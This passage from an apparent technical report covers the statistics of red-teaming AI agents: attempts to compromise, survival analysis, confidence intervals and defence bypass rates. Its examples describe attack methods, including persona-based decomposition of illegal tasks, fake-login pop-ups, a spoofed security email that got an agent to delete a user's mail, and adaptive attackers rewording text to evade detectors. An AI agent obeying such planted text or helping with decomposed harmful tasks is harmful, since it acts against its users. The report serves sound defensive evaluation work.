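These units can give different impressions of the same attack. Suppose an attack program succeeds on its 40th attempt. Each attempt takes three minutes, and the program makes eight at a time, so the search lasts 15 minutes. At 30 cents an attempt, it costs $12. But a specialist first spent six hours adapting the program to this agent, at $100 an hour, which brings the total to $612. A critic could say that the agent was compromised in 15 minutes, and its developer could say that compromising it cost over $600. The next scenario might cost only $12, because the specialist's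 work is already done.

Attempts are the easiest unit to record and for other testers to reproduce, so it makes sense to report them in every test. Expert hours are more informative when people write the attacks, since a person may think for a day before making one attempt. Measuring effort in money lets testers compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. Littlewood and colleagues note that people already judged encryption this way, by comparing the cost of reading the data with its value to the attacker.

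Counting agent steps shows how long a safeguard has to intervene once the agent starts to obey the planted text.

### When the clock starts

A time to compromise may be short only because the clock started late. TechTarget describes a dispute over a Verizon report, which found that the time from an attacker's first action to the initial compromise was usually seconds or minutes. A critic objected that this measurement left out the attackers' preparation. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password in seconds may have spent far longer stealing it.

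The same problem arises with agents. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pop-ups that persuade web agents to log in on a fake page. A language model wrote the text for each pop-up, and two automated evaluators predicted whether an agent would obey it. If they rejected all the first versions, the program revised them and tried again. Attempts were counted only once a real agent visited the finished page. An attack that succeeded on "attempt 1" may therefore have followed several rejected drafts.

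Testers can reasonably leave out preparation if they say so, and doing so can even be helpful, because preparation and search recur at different rates. An attacker may build a program once, run it for every new scenario, and then use each finished text on thousands of agents. Readers can apply separate figures for preparation and search to the attacker they have in mind.

### Scenarios in which no attack succeeds

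Suppose a tester allows up to ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and stops each scenario at its first success. In five scenarios, the attack first succeeds on attempts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, respectively. In the other five, all ten attempts fail, so those observations are censored and their values are known only to be more than 10.

The mean over successes uses only the five known values, which gives 15 ÷ 5, or 3.0 attempts, even though the agent resisted all ten attempts in half the scenarios.

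The mean over successes can also make a safer agent look easier to compromise. Suppose a second agent is compromised on the first attempt in one scenario and never in the other nine. Its mean over successes is 1.0, so it looks three times as easy to compromise as the first agent, even though the attacker succeeded in one scenario instead of five. Improving an agent can also make it look worse. If a new safeguard stopped the first agent's two slowest compromises, on attempts 4 and 7, its mean over successes would drop from 3.0 to 1.3.

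The capped mean counts each censored scenario as 10 attempts. For the first agent it is (15 + 50) ÷ 10, or 6.5, and for the second it is 9.1, so the ranking is now correct. The 6.5 is the average number of attempts the tester made per scenario. It is lower than the average time to compromise, because the true values for the five censored scenarios are all higher than 10 and some may be infinite.

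The capped mean also depends on the cap. If the tester had allowed 100 attempts and found no more successes, the same agent's capped mean would have been 51.5. Capped means are comparable only if they use the same cap.

A median avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how far above it the censored values lie. But it can be calculated only if the attacker succeeds in at least half the scenarios. For the second agent, the tester can report only that the median is more than 10 attempts.

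### Discovery curves and hazards

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which accounts for censored observations without inventing values for them. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents.

They plot a discovery curve, the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded by each point in the test. They also use the hazard, the chance that an attack succeeds at a given point if all earlier attacks failed. The table gives both for the first agent.

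| Attempt | Scenarios with no success so far | New successes | Hazard | Discovery curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 40% |
| 5 and 6 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 8 to 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

When every scenario has the same budget, the discovery curve is simply the per-scenario rate at each number of attempts, in the order the attacker made them. If some scenarios end early, testers need the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which puts the hazards into the formula given earlier for an adaptive attacker:

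discovery at attempt s = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₛ)

Suppose the website copy crashed after three failed attempts in one of the five censored scenarios. That scenario counts in the hazards for the first three attempts but not in the later ones. The hazard becomes 1 in 6 at attempt 4 and 1 in 5 at attempt 7, and the curve ends at 53%. Treating the crashed scenario as surviving all ten attempts would give 50%, and deleting it would give 56%.

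The estimator assumes that scenarios end early for reasons unrelated to how vulnerable they are, such as a random crash. If a tester abandons scenarios because they look hopeless, this assumption fails and the resulting curve will be too high.

Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve in one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD). It is the sum of the curve's values up to the budget:

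RMJD = 20% + 30% + 30% + 40% + 40% + 40% + 50% + 50% + 50% + 50% = 4.0

A higher number means the attacker succeeded earlier or in more scenarios. The maximum is 10, for an agent that is compromised on the first attempt in every scenario. A scenario contributes 10 points if the agent is compromised on attempt 1, 4 points if on attempt 7, and none if the agent is never compromised. Dividing the total of 40 points by ten scenarios gives 4.0 again. The second agent scores 1.0, so it correctly ranks as the stronger of the two.

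One advantage of RMJD over the capped mean is that it distinguishes a compromise on the last attempt from no compromise at all. The capped mean records both as 10, while RMJD gives one point for the former and none for the latter. Both metrics depend on the attempt budget, and neither shows the shape of the discovery curve. An agent that is compromised on the first attempt in four of ten scenarios and never in the rest also has an RMJD of 4.0. Further attempts would not compromise that agent in any more scenarios in this test, whereas they raised the first agent's discovery curve from 20% to 50%.

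### Why hazards rise and fall

Littlewood and colleagues expected two opposing effects on the hazard. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as the good ideas run out. But attackers also learn from failure, which should raise the hazard. If the two effects cancel out, the hazard is constant and the average time to compromise is 1 divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 1% per attempt gives an average of 100 attempts.

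The hazard for a whole suite can also fall because its scenarios differ. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 40% chance of success in half the scenarios and none in the rest, the hazard is 20% on the first attempt, 15% on the second and 11% on the third, because vulnerable scenarios drop out once they are compromised. A falling hazard is therefore weak evidence that an attacker is running out of ideas. Repeating the search several times in the same scenario would help distinguish the two explanations.

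### STING

Talokar and colleagues developed these measures for STING, a program that tests whether agents will help with illegal tasks. Its attacker is a malicious user who talks to the agent directly and does not plant text on a web page. The success rates therefore do not apply to indirect prompt injection attacks, but the same analysis would work for those attacks.

STING uses four AI roles. A strategist invents a harmless-looking character and divides the illegal task into steps. An attacker plays that character and asks the agent for one step at a time. One judge checks whether the agent refused, and another checks whether it completed the step. If the agent did not complete the step, the attacker uses the judges' feedback to ask again. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every step.

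STING measures effort in strategies, each consisting of one character and plan. It tries up to ten strategies on each scenario, with up to ten turns of conversation in each, and stops at the first success. The strategist writes ten plans at a time, before the agent has responded to any, so one plan's failure doesn't improve the next. The attacker can still adapt within a conversation.

The tests used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, each worded four ways, making 176 scenarios. The table gives the results in English. The harm score measures how much of the task the agent carried out with its tools, from 0 to 100.

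| Agent's model | Success within ten strategies | Harm score, single request | Harm score, STING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 16.0 | 32.3 |

STING's harm scores are roughly double those for a single request on three of the five models. STING's score for each scenario is the best result from up to ten strategies, so some of the increase may come from the extra tries rather than the planning.

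RMJD ranked the models in the same order as the success rates did, and the order was consistent across different numbers of strategies. RMJD would be more useful for comparing two models that reach the same final success rate at different speeds. Most of the harm came early, as harm scores with a budget of five strategies were only about 9% lower on average than with a budget of ten.

The strength of a strategy depends on the model that generates it, however. Talokar and colleagues replaced the models in STING with weaker ones, in stages, and attacked Qwen3-Next in three languages with a budget of five strategies. Weaker judges and a weaker attacker made little difference. When they also replaced the strategist, Gemini 3 Pro, with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, the average harm score fell from 69.7 to 58.8. A time to compromise measured in strategies is therefore incomplete without the strategist's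 name.

### Comparing hazards

Survival analysis can also estimate how much one feature of an attack changes the hazard. Talokar and colleagues ran STING in seven languages and used a Cox model to compare each language with English on the same tasks. Each comparison produces a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that, among scenarios that have survived so far, the next strategy is about twice as likely to succeed as it would be in English.

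For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio for Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 (a 95% confidence interval), so attacks in Urdu succeeded sooner than attacks in English. For Qwen3-Next, the ratio for Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74, so attacks in Telugu took longer to succeed. The conversations suggested that this was because Qwen3-Next often used the tools imperfectly and so failed to deliver what the attacker wanted, not because it was more cautious in Telugu. A longer time to compromise can reflect incompetence, just as a low completion rate can.

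The Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the test. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) found that this assumption can fail. It studied nine chat models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change their answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and a conversation that was still correct after eight messages was censored.

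An abrupt change of topic or wording between messages raised the hazard, but the size of the effect varied over the conversation. The Cox models assume a constant effect, so they fitted poorly. Models that assume a feature stretches or shortens the time to failure had about half the prediction error. The conversations involved no tools or web pages, so the same effects may not occur in browser agents, but Cox models can fit poorly there too if effects vary over time.

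A single ratio cannot describe how two agents compare when the better agent depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. In a hypothetical example, the first agent has a hazard of 20% on the first attempt and zero afterwards, while the second has a hazard of 5% on every attempt. The first agent looks weaker for four attempts, but by the fifth the attacker has succeeded in 23% of scenarios against the second agent and still only 20% against the first. Plotting the two discovery curves would show where they cross.

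### Time to discovery and time per victim

The attempts in STING are a search for an attack that works, whereas *LoginTrap* starts counting only after its search is finished. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages, added their pop-ups, and gave agents ordinary tasks to do there. An attack succeeded if the agent typed made-up personal information into the fake login page. This attacker controls the whole copied page, unlike someone who posts a review on another person's site.

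They ran three tasks three times each on every page, for nine attempts per page. Their page exploitability rate is the share of pages on which at least one attempt succeeded. They also report a capped mean of the number of attempts to the first success, counting nine for pages where no attempt succeeded.

They first tested Browser Use, a program for building web agents, with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The attacks worked on all 80 pages with every model, so page exploitability was 100% and showed no difference between the models. This is unsurprising, because 86% of individual attempts succeeded on average. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, nine in a row would almost never all fail.

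The average number of attempts was more informative. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 typically succeeded on the first attempt, while attacks on GPT-4o took more attempts on several kinds of website. An attack eventually succeeded on every page, so these averages contain no censored values. When Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o with two other agent programs, Skyvern and LiteWebAgent, all nine attempts failed on a few pages. The averages for those programs count each such page as 9, so they understate how many attempts success would have taken.

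The attacker did nothing between the nine attempts on a page, so the pop-up stayed the same and only the user's task and the agent's behaviour varied. The count therefore measures how many visits it takes to get the first victim. It leaves out the attacker's effort, which went into preparing the attack.

A machine with an unrepaired fault may run for a long time before it fails again. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some security vulnerabilities, by contrast, allow many more breaches with little effort after the first. An attacker who has found a text that hijacks an agent can reuse it until the developer fixes the agent or the website removes the text.

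Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts on a private copy of an agent to find a text that works 30% of the time. The attacker plants the text on a page, and 1,000 agents read it before the website takes it down. The attacker can expect about 300 victims, which is less than one search attempt per victim. Once the text has been found, the attacker gains about one victim for every three agents that read the page.

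If a better safeguard doubled the search to 400 attempts without making the finished text less reliable, the attacker would still get 300 victims, or one for every 1.3 attempts. If the website removed the text after 100 visits instead of 1,000, there would be about 30 victims. A longer time to compromise can delay the first attack and deter people who expect to gain little, but it does not limit the damage once an attacker succeeds.

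The time one tester needs may also be much longer than the time until somebody succeeds. Littlewood and colleagues show that if attackers are alike and independent and the hazard is constant, only the total effort matters, so at least one of a hundred people making ten attempts each is as likely to succeed as one person making 1,000 attempts. Real attackers often waste some of their effort by trying the same ideas. But they can also share or sell what they learn, including from their failures, and only one of them has to find an attack that the others can copy.

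## Calculating uncertainty when the attack suite is small

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards. The suite had 123 test cases in 29 scenarios, so 23.6% is 29 successes. The match with the number of scenarios is a coincidence. In one successful attack, an email posing as a security notice got Claude to delete the user's emails without asking.

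Another 123 cases of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different rate. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals should include the true rate. For the pilot, the interval is about 17% to 32% if the 123 cases are independent. If cases from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the interval could easily be 12% to 36%.

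### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach this interval:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of attempts. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For the pilot, the formula gives a range of 16% to 31%, which is reasonable.

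The formula breaks down when successes are rare. If no attack succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that no attack could ever succeed. Suppose the true rate is 1% and testers make 100 attempts. They have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, so at least that share of their "95%" intervals would miss the true rate.

A larger test does not reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the textbook interval includes a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 attempts, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because the interval for a single success just reaches 0.5% with 591 attempts and just misses it with 592.

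*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that AI developers publish standard errors with their test results and calculate them from the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts this method for tests with thousands of questions but not for tests with fewer than a few hundred. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval calculated this way included the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The simulations used true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the interval is less reliable for a suite in which attacks rarely succeed.

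### Wilson and exact intervals

The Wilson interval considers every possible true rate and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It calculates the standard error from each possible rate instead of the observed one, so it never shrinks to nothing. If r is the observed rate, the result is:

centre = (successes + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(n × r × (1 − r) + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

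For the pilot, the centre is 24.4% and the half-width is 7.4 percentage points, which gives the 17% to 32% above.

The 95% exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes a possible true success rate if that rate would produce at least as many successes as observed, or at most as many, less than 2.5% of the time. The calculation does not use a normal approximation.

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
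|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 22% | 0% to 23% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 29 of 123 | 16% to 31% | 17% to 32% | 16% to 32% |

The exact interval includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative and prefer Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval for 40 attempts or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their Bayesian method starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For the pilot, it also gives 17% to 32%.

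The Wilson interval misses the true rate too often when that rate is very low. With 100 attempts and a true rate just below 0.18%, it includes the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single success puts the lower limit above the true rate. This error makes an agent look more vulnerable than it is, which is usually less dangerous than the reverse. But a tester who needs a guarantee, for example to state that a rate is below some limit, should use the exact interval.

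### What zero successes can show

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the upper 95% limit. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a simple approximation, the rule of three:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

So if 100 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, and if 3,000 all fail, it is 0.1%. This limit is slightly lower than the exact one in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading about operations with no reported complications, and advised using it only for more than 30 patients.

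A test with no successful attacks can rule out a high success rate but still be poor evidence against a low one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark with 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with none, the upper limit on its true compliance rate is 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would also comply with none 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 requests.

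Anthropic now reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Chrome, tested with a combination of known attack techniques, but does not give the number of attempts. An upper limit that low would require about 3,750 independent attempts, even if none succeeded.

The 2025 pilot also included a small set of browser-specific attacks, such as instructions hidden in form fields or tab titles. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic says the set covered four types of attack but doesn't say how many cases it had. The smallest number of cases that can produce 35.7% is 14, with five successes.

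If there were 14 cases, the exact upper limit after zero successes would be 19%. With 28 cases it would be 10%, and with 42 it would be 7%. These limits assume that the cases are independent, but cases of the same type may all fail for the same reason. If cases of the same type always had the same outcome, the test would contain only four independent results, and the upper limit would be 53%. Anthropic had also developed safeguards with these attacks in mind. The 0% is therefore decent evidence that the safeguards stop these attacks, but very little evidence about other attacks on browsers.

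### The design effect

Statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when cases are related. Suppose each scenario has m cases. Each result has variance v, and any two results from the same scenario have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the number of successes in one scenario is the sum of the m variances of the individual results and m(m − 1) covariances between pairs of results.

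variance = m × v + m(m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the cases were independent, the variance would be m × v. The design effect is the part in square brackets:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would provide the same information. The pilot had 123 cases across 29 scenarios, or about 4.2 per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3.2 × 0.5 = 2.6, so the effective sample size is 123 ÷ 2.6, or about 47.

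The standard error grows by a factor of 1.62, the square root of the design effect. Multiplying the Wilson interval's half-width of 7.4 points by 1.62 gives 12 points, so the interval becomes 12% to 36%. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

Anthropic has not published the correlation, and 0.5 is only an assumption. The table shows how much it matters.

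| Correlation within a scenario | Effective sample size | Interval for the 23.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 17% to 32% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 16% to 33% |
| 0.5 | 47 | 12% to 36% |
| 0.74 | 36 | 11% to 38% |
| 1 | 29 | 9% to 40% |

The correlation of 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which studies school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in a template. A model that solved one version usually solved the others. Programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Attack cases that reword one idea seem closer to the maths problems, but testers should estimate the correlation from their own results or from earlier tests. The table also assumes scenarios of equal size. If a few scenarios contained most of the 123 cases, the effective sample size would be smaller.

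An interval that ignores the correlation can be much too narrow. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems, ten from each of ten templates, and calculated the usual 95% interval for each set. Only 51% of the intervals included the model's true score. Widening them by a factor of the square root of the design effect, with the correlation estimated from other questions, raised this to 93%.

The correction worked less well for the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 tries, where only 76% of the widened intervals included the true value. The per-scenario rate at k is the same kind of measure, so its corrected interval may still be too narrow.

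### The pilot with safeguards

With the new safeguards, the attack success rate on the main suite was 11.2%. No whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic may have averaged repeated runs or left out some cases. The nearest count is 14, which gives a rate of 11.4% and a Wilson interval of 7% to 18%. Applying the same design effect as before widens the interval to 3% to 22%.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The uncertainty hardly affects that judgement, because even 3% would be alarming for an agent that can delete email. It matters more for Anthropic's claim of a meaningful improvement, because the intervals without and with the safeguards, 12% to 36% and 3% to 22%, overlap. That overlap doesn't settle whether the safeguards helped, and comparing results case by case is a better way to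 judge them.

### Which unit to resample

A confidence interval describes how the result would vary if someone repeated the test. Testers therefore have to decide what a repeat would change.

| Claim | Unit |
|---|---|
| This planted text works this often on this page | One attempt |
| Attacks like these work this often in new scenarios | A scenario with all its attempts |
| New templates of this kind would work this often | A template with all its attempts |
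| This adaptive search finds a working attack this often | One complete search |

When a claim is about scenarios, treating each attempt as an independent sample can make the confidence interval far too narrow. In the earlier example, attacks have a 40% chance of success in half the scenarios and none in the rest. If testers sample 30 scenarios and make 100 attempts on each, the standard error of the average rate is 3.7 percentage points. Treating the 3,000 attempts as independent gives 0.7 points, about a fifth of the correct figure. More attempts on the same scenarios would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from which 30 scenarios the testers sampled.

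Miller found the same problem in ordinary tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, calculating the standard error by passage instead of by question tripled it.

The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate uncertainty with the scenario as the unit. A program draws scenarios at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original suite, so some repeat and others are left out. It keeps all the attempts for each scenario it draws. The program then calculates the success rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, resamples its 90 cases 10,000 times. The same method works for discovery curves with censored times.

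The bootstrap can't add variety that the suite lacks. When Qiu resampled whole templates from sets of only ten, 85% of the intervals included the true score. For programming tasks, 53% of the intervals included it when the tasks came from two software projects, and none did when they came from one.

The bootstrap also can't handle a test with no successes, because every resample will have none either. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compared attacks on agents that had a long history of earlier work with attacks on agents starting afresh. No attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in either condition, so the paper reports the bootstrap result as "degenerate" instead of presenting 0% to 0% as an interval. *AttackEval* (2026) uses the bootstrap for categories of 25 prompts each. If all 25 failed, the bootstrap would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 13%.

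Developers often leave out the counts readers need to choose a unit of analysis. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and flagged four prompts. The interval for the share of prompts flagged is 0.3% to 3.1%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses flagged, which is closer to what users experience.

The same difficulty affects the later Chrome result for Claude Opus 4.5, described at the start of this report, because Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* does not give the number of test environments. If there were ten environments with 100 attempts in each, a 1% rate would mean ten successes, all of which could have come from one environment.

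### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

Some scenarios are hard for every agent and others are easy. A paired comparison takes the difference between two agents' results on each scenario, which removes the variation in difficulty that affects both agents alike. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra tests.

Suppose testers try the same 60 scenarios on two agents. Attacks succeed in 18 scenarios against agent A and 10 against agent B, a difference of 13 percentage points. If the agents had faced different scenarios, the interval for the difference would run from −2 to 28 points. Because that interval includes zero, the testers could not rule out that the agents are equally vulnerable.

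The scenario-by-scenario results contain more information. Suppose attacks succeed against both agents in nine scenarios, against only A in nine and against only B in one. Only the ten scenarios where the outcomes differ help show which agent is safer. If the agents were equally vulnerable, each of those ten would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses to compare an automated attacker with ready-made attacks on the same AgentDojo tasks.

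In Anthropic's pilot, 29 attacks succeeded without the safeguards and 14 with them, a difference of 12 percentage points in the success rate. With a design effect of 2.6, an unpaired comparison gives an interval of −3 to 27 points. If the safeguards stopped 15 attacks that had worked before and let through none that had failed, a paired comparison with the same design effect would give about 3 to 22 points, which excludes zero. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the results for each case.

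### Reporting the best of many variants

A standard confidence interval assumes that the tester chose the attack before seeing the results. Reporting the best of 20 variants inflates the measured rate, as described earlier, and the interval can then miss the true rate. If each of the 20 variants has a true rate of 10% and gets 50 independent attempts, the best one has a 39% chance of succeeding ten or more times. The Wilson interval for ten successes in 50 attempts is 11% to 33%, which excludes the true rate.

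If the tester can't run the winning variant again, they can divide the 5% risk of error among the 20 variants by calculating a 99.75% interval for each. For ten successes in 50 runs, the interval is 8% to 41%, which includes the true rate.

Small attack suites also make comparisons uncertain. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 of 72 under another. If the two sets were equally safe, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Correcting for the study's other safety comparisons raised that figure to 58%.

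### How many cases a comparison needs

Before running a test, testers can calculate how many cases they need to detect a given difference. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For two agents tested on separate, independent cases with true rates p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

cases per agent = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

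The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above that for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Telling a 20% attack success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 cases per agent. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, and by Kaur's calculation telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670. As agents improve, testers therefore need much larger suites to show that one agent's rate is half another's.

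Related cases raise the number needed further. With the pilot's structure and a correlation of 0.5 between cases in the same scenario, distinguishing a 2% attack success rate from a 1% rate would take about 6,100 cases in 1,400 scenarios. Testing both agents on the same scenarios lowers the number needed. If the less safe agent failed every scenario that the safer one failed, about 780 independent scenarios would be enough, though real agents' failures are unlikely to overlap so completely.

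A team with only 100 scenarios can still learn whether an agent has a serious weakness, but it can't rank two agents that both resist about 98% or 99% of attacks.

### Errors that no interval covers

All these calculations deal with sampling error, which is the chance variation in which cases and runs ended up in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this from systematic error, which more data cannot remove. The judge described earlier, with a false positive rate of 1%, turned a true success rate of 0.5% into a measured rate of 1.4%. With 100,000 independent attempts, the interval would be narrow, about 1.4% to 1.5%, but would still exclude the true rate.

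Confidence intervals also do not cover attacks that nobody thought of. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no upper bound on the success rate for a different mix of attacks unless there is some reason to think it resembles the mix in the suite. CAISI's testers could have repeated the ready-made attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet across thousands of similar tasks and obtained a narrow interval around 11%, far below the 81% that their new attack achieved.

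## Measuring how often attacks get past a defence

A defence can act on the page content, the actions the agent proposes or the agent's own instructions. Testers have to count different things to measure the bypass rate of each type of defence.

| Where the defence acts | Example | An attack gets past when | The rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page content | A filter scans each page before the agent reads it | The filter lets the page through | All attacked pages |
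| Proposed actions | A second model compares each action with the user's request | The check allows an action that serves the attacker | Runs in which the agent proposed such an action |
| The agent's instructions | A standing warning to ignore orders in web pages | The agent obeys the planted text anyway | All runs on attacked pages |

An action check's bypass rate should be measured only over attacks the agent has started to obey. Suppose an agent ignores 95 of 100 attacks and the check stops four of the other five. The bypass rate is one in five. A tester who divided by all 100 attacks would report 1% and wrongly credit the check for the attacks the agent ignored.

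A warning in the agent's instructions does not flag attacks, so an attack gets past it exactly when it compromises the agent. Testers can measure the warning's effect only by also running the same attacks without it.

### Why bypass is not compromise

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on an agent with a page filter. Ten get past the filter, and 30 would hijack the agent if it had no filter. The number of compromises can be anything from 0 to 10, depending on how many of the ten attacks that got past are among those 30.

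If 10% of attacks get past the filter and 30% hijack the agent when there is no filter, multiplying the two rates gives three compromises per 100 attacks. This assumes that the two outcomes are independent, but the attacks that get past the filter may hijack the agent at a very different rate from 30%. If the texts that work best on the agent are also the easiest for the filter to recognise, there will be fewer than three compromises. An adaptive attacker raises the number by discarding every text that fails against either the filter or the agent.

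*BrowseSafe++* shows how wrong the multiplication can be. Its detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, scanned each page before an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it, and substituted a notice for any page it flagged. On 1,024 tasks with fixed attacks, the detector blocked 94.5% of the attacked pages, a bypass rate of 5.5%. Without the detector, 41 of the attacks succeeded. Multiplying 41 by 5.5% gives about two expected successes with the detector on, but there were 14. Some of these may have happened on blocked pages, since the block itself can achieve an attacker's goal of disrupting the user's task.

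The attacker then revised its text up to 64 times per task, and in 83% of tasks it found an attack that both got past the detector and hijacked the agent. Multiplying the 5.5% bypass rate by the 93.6% success rate without the detector would have predicted about 5%.

A model can also recognise an attack and still obey it. *BrowseSafe++* gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed the planted text, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. A model's score as a detector is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists attacks as an agent.

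### AdaptiveVPI

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of defence with a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. It uses copies of ten real websites, each with one ordinary user task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The attacker controls a pop-up on the page and where its button leads. The benchmark combines six pop-ups with three attacker goals: getting the agent to download a file, type into a fake login form or grant a permission. That makes 180 pages for each of two agents, or 360 in all. One agent receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both use Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

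The benchmark records how far each attack gets:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types something into the login form or sends the permission.

Download attacks have no page to reach, so they count only towards compromise. Page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs determine all three outcomes, without a language model as judge. If a defence raises an alarm or blocks an action, only the actions the agent had already taken count.

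The fixed attacks come from an attacker who knows the website and the user's task but not the defence. The adaptive attacker also knows how the defence works, including what it reads, its prompts or examples and its decision rules, but cannot see its weights. This attacker has up to ten rounds per page and after each one receives the defence's explanation or, for defences that only change the agent's instructions, the agent's responses and actions. The attacker can then reword the pop-up and change some of the page's appearance, but not the user's task or the attack's goal. Zhang and colleagues ran each finished page three more times and published the rates from those runs.

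The table gives compromise rates for some of the defences. WARD-2B and SnapGuard scan pages, and DeAction checks proposed actions. The last two change the agent's instructions, one with a warning from WASP and the other with worked examples of cautious behaviour.

| Defence | Screenshots and page elements, fixed | Screenshots and page elements, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive |
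|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
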